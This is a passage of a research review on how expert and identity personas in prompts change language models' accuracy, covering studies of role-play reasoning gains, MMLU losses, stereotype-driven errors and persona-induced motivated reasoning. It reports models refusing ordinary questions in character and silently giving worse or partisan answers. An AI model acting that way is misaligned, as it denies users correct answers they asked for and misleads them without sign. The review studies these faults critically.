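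A model that can work out that the answer is 45 can easily give a wrong answer instead, because almost any other number will do. A role can correct a wrong answer only if the model is able to find the right one and the role makes it do so. A role that lowers accuracy is therefore no evidence that a role can raise it above the model's default.

The toy calculation of careful and careless authors gives the same result. If a model already gives careful authors a weight of 95 percent, an expert role can raise its accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but a role that lowers the weight to 5 percent would reduce its accuracy by 45 points. The same mechanism produces both changes, and they differ in size because the default weight is already close to the maximum.

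The age personas in Salewski and colleagues' study seem to follow this pattern. In one test, Vicuna repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payouts. Its rewards increased with the persona's age up to 20, but age had no significant effect between 20 and 60. In another test, ChatGPT described 196 types of car in about 45 words each, and a separate image model used the descriptions to identify photographs. It identified about 4 percent correctly from the descriptions of a two-year-old persona and 54.9 percent from those of a 20-year-old. ChatGPT had the same information about cars under both personas, but the younger one kept it from using the words that would have distinguished one car from another. Neither test measures factual accuracy directly, and neither shows that a 20-year-old persona works better than no persona.

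Roles that lower accuracy support one part of the argument for expert roles, because they show that a model can adjust its answers, and not only its tone, to a stated level of ability. An expert role could then improve accuracy if the model's default answers were well below what it could do. But comparing an expert with an uneducated persona, an average student or an expert in the wrong field can't show that the default answers are that poor, because the difference can be large even when the expert is no more accurate than the default.

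## Differences between tasks and between models

Role prompts produce some of their largest gains on puzzles and arithmetic. In one experiment, a role prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy at joining the last letters of four words from 24 to 84 percent. On factual questions, a widely reported 2026 paper found that roles lowered accuracy. Both results could be right, because a role can lead a model to write out its reasoning, which helps far more with puzzles than with facts. But the gain depends heavily on the model, and the evidence for the loss is weaker than the headlines suggest.

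### Large gains on reasoning in 2023

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, introduced the role in a separate exchange before the question. For arithmetic, the user told the model that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was one of its students, and the model replied that it was happy to help. The researchers sampled several replies, chose the one most in character, and put the same two messages before every question, so that the model appeared to have already accepted the role.

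They tested this on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They compared role prompts with the question alone and with the question plus "Let's think step by step", a sentence that usually makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and the last column shows whether the model already wrote out its reasoning when given only the question.

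| Test | Question alone | "Step by step" | Role | Reasons unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.3 | 95.0 | 97.0 | Yes |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 | Yes |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 88.6 | 86.6 | 91.1 | Yes |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 | Yes |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 | Yes |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.3 | 76.3 | 83.8 | Yes |
| CSQA (common sense) | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 | Yes |
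| StrategyQA (everyday facts) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 | Yes |
| Date Understanding | 67.8 | 65.9 | 69.9 | Yes |
| Last Letter | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 | No |
| Coin Flip | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 | No |
| Object Tracking | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 | No |

Most of the benefit comes from the last three tests, where the role added an average of 41 points and "Let's think step by step" added 36. On the other nine, the role added about 3 points and the step-by-step sentence lowered scores by about 1. The role added 2.7 points on CSQA and 1 point on StrategyQA, the two tests that depend most on knowledge of the world.

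The roles for the last three tests also include more than a claim of expertise. In Coin Flip, the model plays a coin that always knows which side is up. In Object Tracking, it plays a recorder who will "fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to write down every swap.

### Why written reasoning helps more with a puzzle than with a fact

A language model writes its answer piece by piece and does a limited amount of computation for each piece. To join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" without writing out the steps, it has to find all four letters and put them in order before it writes anything. If it writes each letter down first, it can use that letter in the next step. Given only the question, ChatGPT answered "saznln". Given the role of a teacher, it listed each word with its last letter and then joined the letters into the correct answer, "sann".

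Recalling who painted a portrait usually involves no such steps, so a model that can't recall the name directly may have nothing useful to write down first. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning does help with some facts. A role can produce this benefit only if the model would otherwise answer without reasoning and the prompt doesn't restrict the answer to a single letter or number.

AQuA is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT already wrote out its reasoning there. The role still gained 26 of 254 questions, while the step-by-step sentence gained one. Kong and colleagues conclude that the role makes the reasoning better as well as more likely. Their trials with different wordings support this only in part:

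- "You are a math teacher", with a request to answer the question, scored 57.1 percent.
- An excellent teacher who always teaches correctly, with the user as a student, scored 60.2 percent.
- A similar description followed by the model's acceptance of the role scored 61.4 percent.
- The same exchange with one more sentence in the model's reply, about exploring the wonders of mathematics, scored 63.8 percent.

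The last sentence contains no algebra, yet the model answered six more questions correctly with it. Because the researchers compared the wordings on the AQuA test itself, the best score probably includes some luck.

Expertise also mattered less than the teacher role suggests. ChatGPT scored 60.2 percent on AQuA as a mathematician and 59.8 percent, one question fewer, as a police officer or a farmer. It scored 56.3 percent as a doctor and 55.5 percent as a writer. Only the roles that imply weakness, a careless student (51.6 percent) and a beginner (45.3 percent), did worse than the question alone. If the role worked by selecting an author who knows algebra, the farmer should have done much worse than the mathematician.

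The gains were smaller with models other than ChatGPT. On the letter puzzle, Kong and colleagues found that the role raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 60 points, but raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 only from 18.8 to 25.8 percent and Vicuna-33B from 2.2 to 5.2 percent. On GSM8K, Llama 2 gained 5 points and Vicuna gained 2. Llama 2 improved at all three sizes tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the benefit was not confined to large models.

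### Twenty models and seven tests

If a role helps mainly by prompting written reasoning, it should add little when the control prompt already includes an instruction to reason. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared a role prompt with a control of this kind in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using 20 models that ranged from open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. In the role prompt, they told the model that it was an expert, such as a mathematician or a physician, and asked it to think step by step. The control was the question followed by "Let's think step by step."

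On AQuA, the role prompt scored higwith 16 of the 20 models, and the median difference was 3.7 points. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions and the closest of the seven tests to factual recall, the role prompt scored higher with 15 models, but the median difference was only 0.8 points. Both differences probably overstate the benefit of the role prompt, because the researchers report only the best combination of role and placement for each model and test. They did not run paired significance tests.

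The largest gain was 44 points, when Gemma 3 12B rose from 23.2 to 67.3 percent on AQuA. The starting score is suspiciously low, since blind guessing would earn 20 percent and the smaller, older Gemma 2 9B scored 52.0 percent with the same control prompt. The marking program takes the first text that looks like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E, so it could record an explanation that begins "A train leaves the station" as answer A. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers that the program could read more easily.

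The same caution applies to the losses. On OpenBookQA, a test of commonsense knowledge, Gemma 3 12B fell from 85.4 percent with the question alone to 51.4 percent with the role. But it scored even lower, 32.8 percent, with "Let's think step by step" and no role. The request for reasoning, or the way longer answers were marked, is a more likely cause of the drop than the role.

Khan and colleagues also tested poet, comedian and politician roles on six of the models. As a poet, GPT-4o mini scored 20.1 percent on AQuA, compared with 78.7 percent in its best expert role. On TriviaQA it lost only 2.8 points. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.9 percent on AQuA as a poet, far below what random guessing would score, which suggests that many replies contained no answer the scoring program could find. With two of OpenAI's models, the politician role scored slightly higher on AQuA than the best expert role.

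### The reported loss on MMLU

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, by Hu, Rostami and Thomason, argues that whether a persona helps depends on the type of task. The paper covers six open models. Three are ordinary instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). A fourth, Mixtral 8x7B, divides its work among several internal networks. The other two are reasoning-distilled models, which are smaller models that learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1.

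Eight of the 12 personas match the task categories of MT-Bench, such as writing, mathematics and coding. The other four describe behaviour: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona comes in three lengths, of about 150, 75 and 5 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The shortest mathematician prompt is "You are a mathematician." The longest lists branches of mathematics and common errors to avoid. The researchers also compared putting personas in the system prompt with putting them in the user message.

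The test of factual accuracy used all 14,042 MMLU questions. Each prompt included five solved examples before the question, and the model's answer was the one of the four letters to which it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was 71.6 percent without a persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest version and 66.3 percent with the longest. Even the shortest version reduced the number of correct answers by about 500, far too many to be due to chance.

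The 71.6 percent seems to describe a single model. In the paper's main table, only Qwen2.5-7B scores close to it. That table leaves out Mixtral and gives these MMLU scores for the other five models:

| Model | Default system prompt | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Persona chosen for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | (no default to remove) | 58.4 | 58.4 |
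| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Personas lowered accuracy in all five models, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. Personas chosen to suit the subject did better than the average persona with two models, worse with two and the same with one.

Comparisons with a model's default prompt need care, because Qwen's default is itself an assistant persona. A persona also replaces the default prompt, and removing Llama's default lowered its score by 4.4 points even when nothing replaced it. The distilled Llama model scored only half a point lower with the chosen persona than with an empty system prompt.

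### The proposed cause

Hu and colleagues suggest that personas improve instruction following but weaken recall. A model learns most of its facts in the first stage of training, when it predicts text, and learns to follow instructions in the second. A persona at the start of the prompt might make the model behave more as the second stage taught it to, which would improve tone, format and the refusal of harmful requests but make facts harder to retrieve. The safety monitor persona did raise the share of attacks that the model refused on the JailbreakBench benchmark, from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

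If this explanation is right, models with more training in following system prompts should lose more accuracy. This holds for the three instruction-tuned models. Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4 points, Qwen lost 2.7, and Llama, which the researchers consider the most optimized for system prompts, lost 22.1. But the order of Llama and Qwen reverses in the reasoning-distilled models, where Llama lost 2.6 points and Qwen lost 18.2.

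The division of tasks into recall and instruction following also looks as if it could have been made after the results were known. On MT-Bench, the paper counts mathematics and coding as knowledge from the first stage because their scores fell, and reasoning and STEM as instruction following because theirs rose. In its example of a mathematical failure, Mistral is asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answers 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counts nine outcomes below 3 instead of one, an error that has little to do with recalling a fact.

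A useful control would replace the persona with neutral text of the same length. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be adding text at the start of the prompt rather than assigning a role.

### A score below chance

Llama's score in the social sciences fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The paper had no persona for the social sciences or for MMLU's "other" subjects, so it used the helpful assistant for both. The table below shows the change in accuracy by subject area, in percentage points.

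| Model | STEM (STEM expert) | Humanities (humanities scholar) | Social sciences (helpful assistant) | Other (helpful assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.5 | −0.2 | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −13.8 | −14.5 | −55.5 | −6.2 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.8 | −2.7 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | −19.7 | −13.2 | −20.7 | −25.7 |

The largest loss therefore came from the assistant persona, which doesn't claim expertise in the social sciences. The same persona lowered Llama's score by only 6.2 points on the "other" subjects, which include medicine and business. It is hard to see why an assistant role would destroy a model's knowledge of economics and psychology but leave most of its knowledge of medicine intact.

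A likely explanation for the below-chance score is that the prompt made the model favour one letter regardless of the question. A model that always chose A, for example, would score whatever share of the questions has A as the right answer, and that share can be below 25 percent. The persona might have this effect if it made the model more inclined to begin with a full sentence, since "A" is also a word. Lost recall alone would only lower the score to about 25 percent. Refused or unreadable answers can't be the cause, because the model wrote no answers and the program only compared the probabilities of the four letters.

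The paper's text and table don't match for Qwen. According to the text, the expert persona did worse than no persona in all four subject areas. In the table, Qwen's scores with the STEM expert and humanities scholar personas equal its baseline to the decimal, and only the helpful assistant persona lowered its score. Two exact matches are also odd, because even a harmless change of prompt usually changes some answers, so the table may contain an error.

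Some of the MT-Bench figures don't match either. The text gives a gain of 0.65 points in extracting information and a loss of 0.20 in the humanities, but the table's figures for Qwen work out to a gain of 0.20 and a loss of 0.85. The text and the table may refer to personas of different lengths. The evidence that personas lower these models' MMLU scores is fairly good, but the size and cause of the loss will remain uncertain until someone reruns the experiment.

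### PRISM, a program that decides when to use a persona

Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. It trains a model on its own output:

1. The model writes questions that each of the 12 personas should be good at answering.
2. It answers each question twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. The same model compares the two answers in both orders. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
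4. A small classifier, called the gate, learns to predict from the question whether the persona would win.
5. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

The gate scores each new question between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the adapter is active. Otherwise, the original model answers alone.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned the adapter on for about 6 percent of MMLU questions and for 73 to 78 percent of the harmful requests in the safety tests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7 percent. In the two reasoning-distilled models, the gate left the adapter off for 97.6 and 99.4 percent of all questions. PRISM protects factual accuracy mostly by not using personas on factual questions, and it offers no evidence that the right persona can raise accuracy.

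The gate also relies on the model's own preferences, without checking them against correct answers. In an early version, the model scored each answer separately and favoured long ones. It preferred Mistral's answers with the mathematician persona in 68 of 100 comparisons, although an outside judge's MT-Bench scores fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona. Comparing answers side by side in both orders was meant to reduce this bias, but a model that treats a false answer as true will probably still prefer it.

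### From small models to "AI"

All five models in the main table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper lists this as a limitation but predicts that the basic pattern will hold at larger sizes. Press reports omitted this limitation. TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert programmer* said in its headline that doing so makes AI worse at its job. Digital Today's *You are an expert prompts can backfire and lower AI accuracy* reported that giving AI the role of a skilled programmer does not improve its code.

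The evidence on programming consists of ten MT-Bench questions per model, too few to establish whether personas generally help or hurt. The chosen persona lowered the coding scores of the three instruction-tuned models but raised those of both reasoning-distilled models, from 5.70 to 6.30 and from 5.10 to 6.55. The average persona raised the scores of those two models by similar amounts, so the programmer role probably contributed little to the gains.

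Tests of stronger models show smaller effects on accuracy. *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025), from the Wharton School, tested six models on 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and on questions from MMLU-Pro. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer. Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy. Wharton's summary, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, reports that the expert label made no difference in most cases, with Gemini 2.0 Flash a notable exception. The six models also included Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even two generations of one product line can respond differently.

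In the test described earlier, Kassis found almost no difference between giving Gemini 3.8 Flash an expert sentence and giving it an assistant prompt. OpenAI's o1 stayed accurate even when Senthil Kumar and colleagues told it to play a weak student. These results suggest that capable models that reason at length depend less on the role, perhaps because they already do what a good role made earlier models do. Nobody in these studies trained the same model with and without extended reasoning, so the cause could also be model size or newer training data.

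### Emergency doctors and everyday complaints

Medical reasoning models are an exception to this pattern. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that writes out its reasoning, in four sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It also tested Google's MedGemma-27B, which does not write out its reasoning. The system prompt was one sentence, such as "You are a" followed by an emergency department job (physician or nurse) or, as a control, "helpful assistant". Another control had no persona.

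The models read a patient's details and chose between staying home, routine care and emergency care. On cases from 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or ministroke, the emergency roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 points. On 201 routine cases, the same roles often lowered it, by about 10 points.

The roles seem to have changed how readily the models sent people to the emergency department. Compared with no persona, medical roles increased the share of patients labelled as emergencies by up to 21 percentage points. A shift like this can raise accuracy without improving medical judgment. A program that sent all patients to the emergency department without assessing them would be right 90 percent of the time in a group where 90 percent needed emergency care, but only 20 percent of the time in a group where 20 percent did.

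When Abdullahi and colleagues combined all the cases, the gains and losses largely cancelled out, leaving a modest improvement. Emergency cases outnumbered routine ones by seven to one, so the same behaviour could produce an overall loss with a different mix of patients. The experiment did not include a family doctor persona, which might have done better on the routine cases, though again this could be because it was less likely to call a case an emergency.

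Describing the emergency physician as cautious or bold didn't reliably control how often the models labelled patients as emergencies. The 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT labelled 72 percent of patients as emergencies in the cautious role and 69 percent in the bold one. With MedGemma the order was reversed, at 85 percent in the cautious role and 87 percent in the bold one.

The researchers also checked whether each model's written answer matched its most probable answer letter. In the routine cases, emergency roles reduced this agreement by about 20 points in some of the smaller models. A persona can therefore affect written answers and letter probabilities differently. Hu and colleagues measured only the most probable letter, so their MMLU losses may differ from those a user would see in written answers.

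### Which differences appear in more than one study

Kim and colleagues found the same jump on the letter puzzle with GPT-4 as Kong and colleagues had found. Two teams' results therefore support the finding that a role can prompt a model to write out its reasoning, though only in models from 2023. This effect matters less now because many models reason without being asked. On AQuA, most results suggest a gain, but its size ranges from one question in one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons to 26 questions in Kong and colleagues' main result.

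There is stronger evidence that unsuitable roles lower accuracy. Scores fell when models were given the role of a careless student (Kong and colleagues), a weak student (Senthil Kumar and colleagues) or a poet (Khan and colleagues). Unreadable answers may explain part of the poet's effect, but a model that follows instructions would be expected to score lower when told to act as a careless or weak student.

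The general loss on MMLU has not been replicated. In Hu and colleagues' main result, apparently from Qwen2.5-7B, a persona of about five tokens lowered the score by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues tested the same model on enough MMLU questions to detect a loss of that size, but none of their short roles had a significant effect. In their test, the model wrote out the number of its answer and saw no solved examples, so the scoring method could explain the disagreement.

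The effect of length is also uncertain. Lengthening the role prompt from 5 to 150 tokens lowered scores by a further 1.7 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment, whereas Kassis's much longer profiles made no clear difference with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hu and colleagues also found that putting the role in the system prompt rather than the user message made a clear difference with Llama but very little with Qwen or Mixtral. Khan and colleagues put the role before the question, after it or on both sides, and found that the best position depended on the model and the test.

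Model size has no consistent effect either. Role prompts improved Llama 2's accuracy at every size Kong and colleagues tested, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas written for individual questions helped larger models more. Both teams compared several sizes within one model family, which is fairer than comparing, say, an 8-billion-parameter Llama with GPT-5, because those models also differ in training.

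## Errors caused by stereotypes about the assigned identity

A role can lower accuracy without mentioning ability. In 2023, telling ChatGPT that it was a physically disabled person made it much worse at answering questions about world history. A persona-induced error occurs when the model answers a question correctly without the role but wrongly, or not at all, with it. These are the questions described earlier as broken by the role. Some answers change by chance, so the evidence has to come from many such questions.

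An assigned identity can cause these errors in at least three ways:

- **Refusal.** The model declines to answer because the character supposedly could not know.
- **Silent error.** The model answers, but reasons worse than it would without the role and gives no sign of it.
- **Partisan judgement.** The model accepts or rejects a claim according to whether it suits the character's views.

A user can see a refusal and remove the role. Silent errors and partisan judgements look like ordinary answers.

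### Nineteen identities and 24 tests

The main study of refusals and silent errors is Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*. They chose 19 personas from five groups:

| Group | Personas |
|---|---|
| Disability | physically disabled, able-bodied |
| Religion | Jewish, Christian, atheist, religious |
| Race | African, Hispanic, Asian, Caucasian |
| Gender | man, woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary |
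| Politics | lifelong Democrat, lifelong Republican, Obama supporter, Trump supporter |

The 4,199 questions came from 24 datasets. Twenty-two were MMLU subjects, including law, medicine, chemistry and moral scenarios. The other two tested knowledge of sports and the ability to write short Python programs. None of the 19 identities is a good reason to expect a lower score on any of these datasets.

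Most of the results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers put each persona in the system prompt using three instructions and ran each combination three times, so every score is an average of nine runs. They used "a human" as the baseline persona after finding no significant difference between it and no persona.

Gupta and colleagues report relative losses in accuracy, which look larger than differences in percentage points. For example, a fall from 60 to 40 percent is a loss of 20 points but a relative loss of 33 percent. Measured this way, the physically disabled and religious personas lost more than 35 percent on average. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant overall loss. About 80 percent of the personas did significantly worse than the baseline on at least one dataset.

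The losses also varied a lot between subjects. The religious persona lost 69 percent in college chemistry but only 11 percent in high school world history, where the physically disabled persona had its largest loss, 64 percent. The African persona did significantly worse on only four of the 24 datasets, while the physically disabled, religious and atheist personas each did significantly worse on at least 20.

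Many of the differences match common stereotypes. The religious persona scored 56 percent lower than the atheist persona in college physics, and the Trump supporter persona scored 27 percent lower than the Obama supporter persona on moral scenarios. When asked directly, the same model answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

The size of the loss also depended on which of the three instructions was used. With one of them, the physically disabled persona's average loss rose from 40 to 53 percent. All three included more than "You are a physically-disabled person". One was to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", and the others were to stay true to the identity's nature or characteristics. Zheng and colleagues, who gave models only a title, found much smaller effects, though they didn't test religion, disability or politics.

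### What the refusals and silent errors looked like

When playing a Trump supporter, GPT-3.5 refused to answer a chemistry question. It wrote that it believed in supporting the President's policies and was therefore "not well-versed in the topic of transition metals". As a physically disabled person, it wrote that it couldn't read any material related to the sociologist Durkheim. As an atheist, it declined a question about absolute poverty and wrote that it didn't believe in a poverty line drawn by a higher power.

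Refusals made up 58 percent of the physically disabled persona's errors, 49 percent of the religious persona's and 35 percent of the atheist persona's, but less than 11 percent for the race, gender and political personas. These are shares of all errors, including questions the model would have got wrong without a persona, so they don't show how many of the additional errors were refusals. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong without a persona and 60 wrong with one, and 35 of those 60 errors (58 percent) are refusals. The refusals could account for all 20 additional errors, or for far fewer if the model mostly refused questions it couldn't answer anyway.

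Gupta and colleagues looked for silent errors by comparing pairs of personas only on questions that the model had answered in both roles. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39 percent lower than the Obama supporter persona. A reader could not detect this gap from a single wrong answer, which would look like any other algebra mistake.

The 39 percent figure is probably higher than the usual effect. The dataset has only 99 questions, and this comparison used one instruction and one run instead of nine. College mathematics is not among the five subjects listed with the largest gaps between these two personas in the nine-run averages. But gaps remained for several pairs after the researchers removed refusals, so refusals don't seem to explain the whole loss.

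### Attempts to remove the effect by instruction

Gupta and colleagues then added 12 instructions to the role and tested them on two pairs of personas, using four MMLU subjects for each pair. The table shows the average relative gap between the personas in each pair for some of these instructions, where a smaller gap is better.

| Added to the role | Physically disabled below able-bodied (%) | Religious below atheist (%) |
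|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 53 |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48 | 51 |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35 | 40 |
| Treat the role as being as competent as any human | 25 | 59 |
| The persona "is an expert in the subject" | 50 | 20 |
| A matching profession, such as "a physically-disabled historian" | 6 | 1 |

No general instruction worked well for both pairs, and some made the gap larger. Telling the model to try its best "while staying within the scope of this role" increased the religious persona's gap to 83 percent, perhaps because the wording also reinforced the role. The researchers conclude that the general instructions had minimal or no effect, which is a little too strong for the disability pair, where several wordings cut the average gap by about 40 percent.

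Naming the right profession was the only change that nearly closed both gaps. This is one of the clearest benefits of an expert role in the literature, but it isn't an Expertise Advantage, because the historian role undid damage caused by another part of the same prompt. Leaving out the disability would presumably have avoided that damage. Naming the right profession also requires knowing the subject in advance, which is often impossible in a conversation. A gap can also close because the better persona gets worse, and these figures don't show how much each persona's own score changed.

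More recent work on bias also casts doubt on such instructions. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) describes growing evidence that changing the prompt doesn't change a model's underlying bias.

### Judging evidence by the character's politics

People often reason towards a conclusion they want to reach, such as one that suits their political party. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A language model might imitate someone who reasons this way, even though it has no party of its own.

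Dash and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. They gave eight models eight personas covering four political and demographic attributes. In two tasks taken from studies of people, the models had to tell true news headlines from false ones and interpret numerical evidence, including evidence about gun control.

In an invented example, crime fell in 220 of 300 cities that banned concealed handguns (73 percent) and in 110 of 130 cities that did not (85 percent). The percentages favour the cities without the ban, but a supporter of the ban might notice only that crime fell in twice as many cities with it and conclude that it worked. Someone who dislikes that conclusion has a reason to check the percentages.

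The models were up to 9 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones when given a persona. On gun control, political personas were up to 90 percent more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the correct answer matched their politics. For example, a 90 percent increase would mean that a persona that was right 50 percent of the time when the answer went against its politics was right 95 percent of the time when the answer matched them. Both figures are relative, and both are maximums, so the typical effect was smaller. Prompts designed to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

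In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models without personas the materials from four studies in which political cues had shifted people's opinions on subjects such as energy policy and tax cuts. The models' responses did not correlate strongly with people's in any of the studies. This fits the idea that the persona causes the motivated reasoning in Dash and colleagues' experiment, and that models don't reason this way by default. The evidence is indirect because Pate and colleagues measured opinions and ratings of arguments, which have no correct answer. Several models also gave too few usable responses for the analysis, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was excluded from all four comparisons.

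A political chatbot can also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to its persona. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) compared left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking bots. The left-leaning bot judged 88 to 91 percent of true headlines correctly, compared with 80 to 86 percent for the right-leaning one. The results were closer on false headlines, at 90 to 91 percent for the left-leaning bot and 85 to 91 percent for the right-leaning one. Each bot could use only certain websites, which may explain the gap.

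### Whether the losses have shrunk

Gupta and colleagues found large differences between models. With GPT-4 Turbo, only five of 12 personas differed significantly from the human baseline, and the disability gap was far smaller. But the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse than the June version, so a newer release isn't necessarily less affected.

In *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) ran a similar test on eight open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Their control prompt was "You are a helpful American assistant" with an instruction to embody that identity. To assign a persona, they inserted one identity, such as "Asian" or "Female", before "American". The table gives the number of correct answers for five of the models.

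| Model | Control | Physically disabled | Lowest of 21 identities | Highest of 21 identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 597 | 584 | 599 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 601 | 590 | 606 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 362 | 358 | 352 | 367 |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 218 | 207 | 267 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 | 165 | 307 |

In the two largest models, no identity lowered the score by more than 1.3 points. The smallest Llama lost almost 14 points as a physically disabled assistant and about 9 as an Asian or Jewish one. Phi-3.5-mini is nearly as small but was barely affected, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

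Yin and Huang also replaced the identities with random strings of characters to measure how much the score changes when the added text is meaningless. Real identities changed scores significantly more than random strings did in four of the eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B. Some of these changes were improvements. Llama 3.1 8B, another of the four, scored higher than the control with 17 of the 21 identities.

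The score of 165 may be low partly because the model refused some problems or gave replies the program couldn't read. If the problems had four options, as is usual, random guessing would get about 250 right, and a model that had only become worse at arithmetic shouldn't score much below that.

An identity can affect a model's judgement even when it has little effect on its test scores. Sorokovikova (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, reports that personas made negligible and mostly random differences to MMLU scores. Signs of bias were clearer when the model graded an answer from a user with a given identity, and the bias was pronounced when the user asked for advice on salary negotiations.

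Later models can be almost unaffected on questions they find easy. In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) tested three models in 15 roles of low, middle or high socioeconomic status on 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every question correctly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.0 percent in the low-status roles and 91.1 percent in the high-status ones. The difference was not significant in this test, but it was in a larger one with 45 roles and 54 questions.

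A perfect score on 28 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent on similar questions, and personas could lower accuracy more on harder ones. Suresh also tested different kinds of personas from the ones that did worst in 2023.

Newer models have also shown large losses on tasks other than exam questions. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested three models on multi-step tasks such as playing a card game, planning household chores and querying a database. In the card game, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 percent when it took the role of a person from Africa, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 61.7 to 37.9 percent when it took the role of a white person. On the database and operating-system tasks, most changes were within 2 to 5 points.

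Stereotypes are only one possible cause of these errors. The model received its persona in a short exchange before the task, in which it also agreed to help. The baseline left out the whole exchange, so any effect of the exchange itself would be counted as an effect of the identity. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 did worse in the card game with all six racial and geographic identities, which suggests that the exchange itself may have lowered performance. A baseline exchange with a neutral role would have tested this.

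Cao and colleagues also attribute small differences to stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini did worse on household tasks with a male persona and better with a female one, which they link to assumptions about housework. But all the household scores are multiples of 2 percent, as they would be with 50 tasks. If there were 50, the model failed three more tasks than the baseline with the male persona and two fewer with the female one, which could easily be chance.

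The losses on exam questions seem to have shrunk considerably in large models, probably to a point or two for most identities, but some small models remain sensitive to the assigned identity. This conclusion is tentative because none of these later studies repeats Gupta and colleagues' full design or tests a model released in 2026.

### Playing a character or answering in a character's voice

Many of these errors are arguably not faults. A model told to play a person should reproduce the gaps in that person's knowledge, and explaining transition metals perfectly in every role would be poor role-play. This argument is stronger because one of Gupta and colleagues' instructions explicitly tells the model to match the persona's knowledge and abilities.

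Users can assign the same role for two different purposes. They may want the model to simulate someone, in which case the right answer is whatever that person would say, even if it is false. Or they may want a correct answer in a certain voice, in which case the role should affect only the wording. Salewski and colleagues ask for simulation with the question "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" A company that gives its customer service chatbot a name and a home town wants correct answers.

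The objection applies only to simulation, and even there it excuses only the errors that the real person would make. Physical disability doesn't stop people from reading about Durkheim, so that refusal is inaccurate even as a simulation. Gupta and colleagues compared the model's answers with an answer key, not with the answers of actual Trump supporters, so we can't tell from their data whether the political personas were accurate.

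Partisan judgement is easier to defend as simulation, because people do it too. A model that reproduces it could be useful to a researcher studying polarization, but not to someone checking whether a headline is true. Even for research, the imitation may not be accurate enough. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, a 2026 paper on simulated survey answers, cites an experiment in which personality personas only partly reproduced people's differing susceptibility to misinformation.

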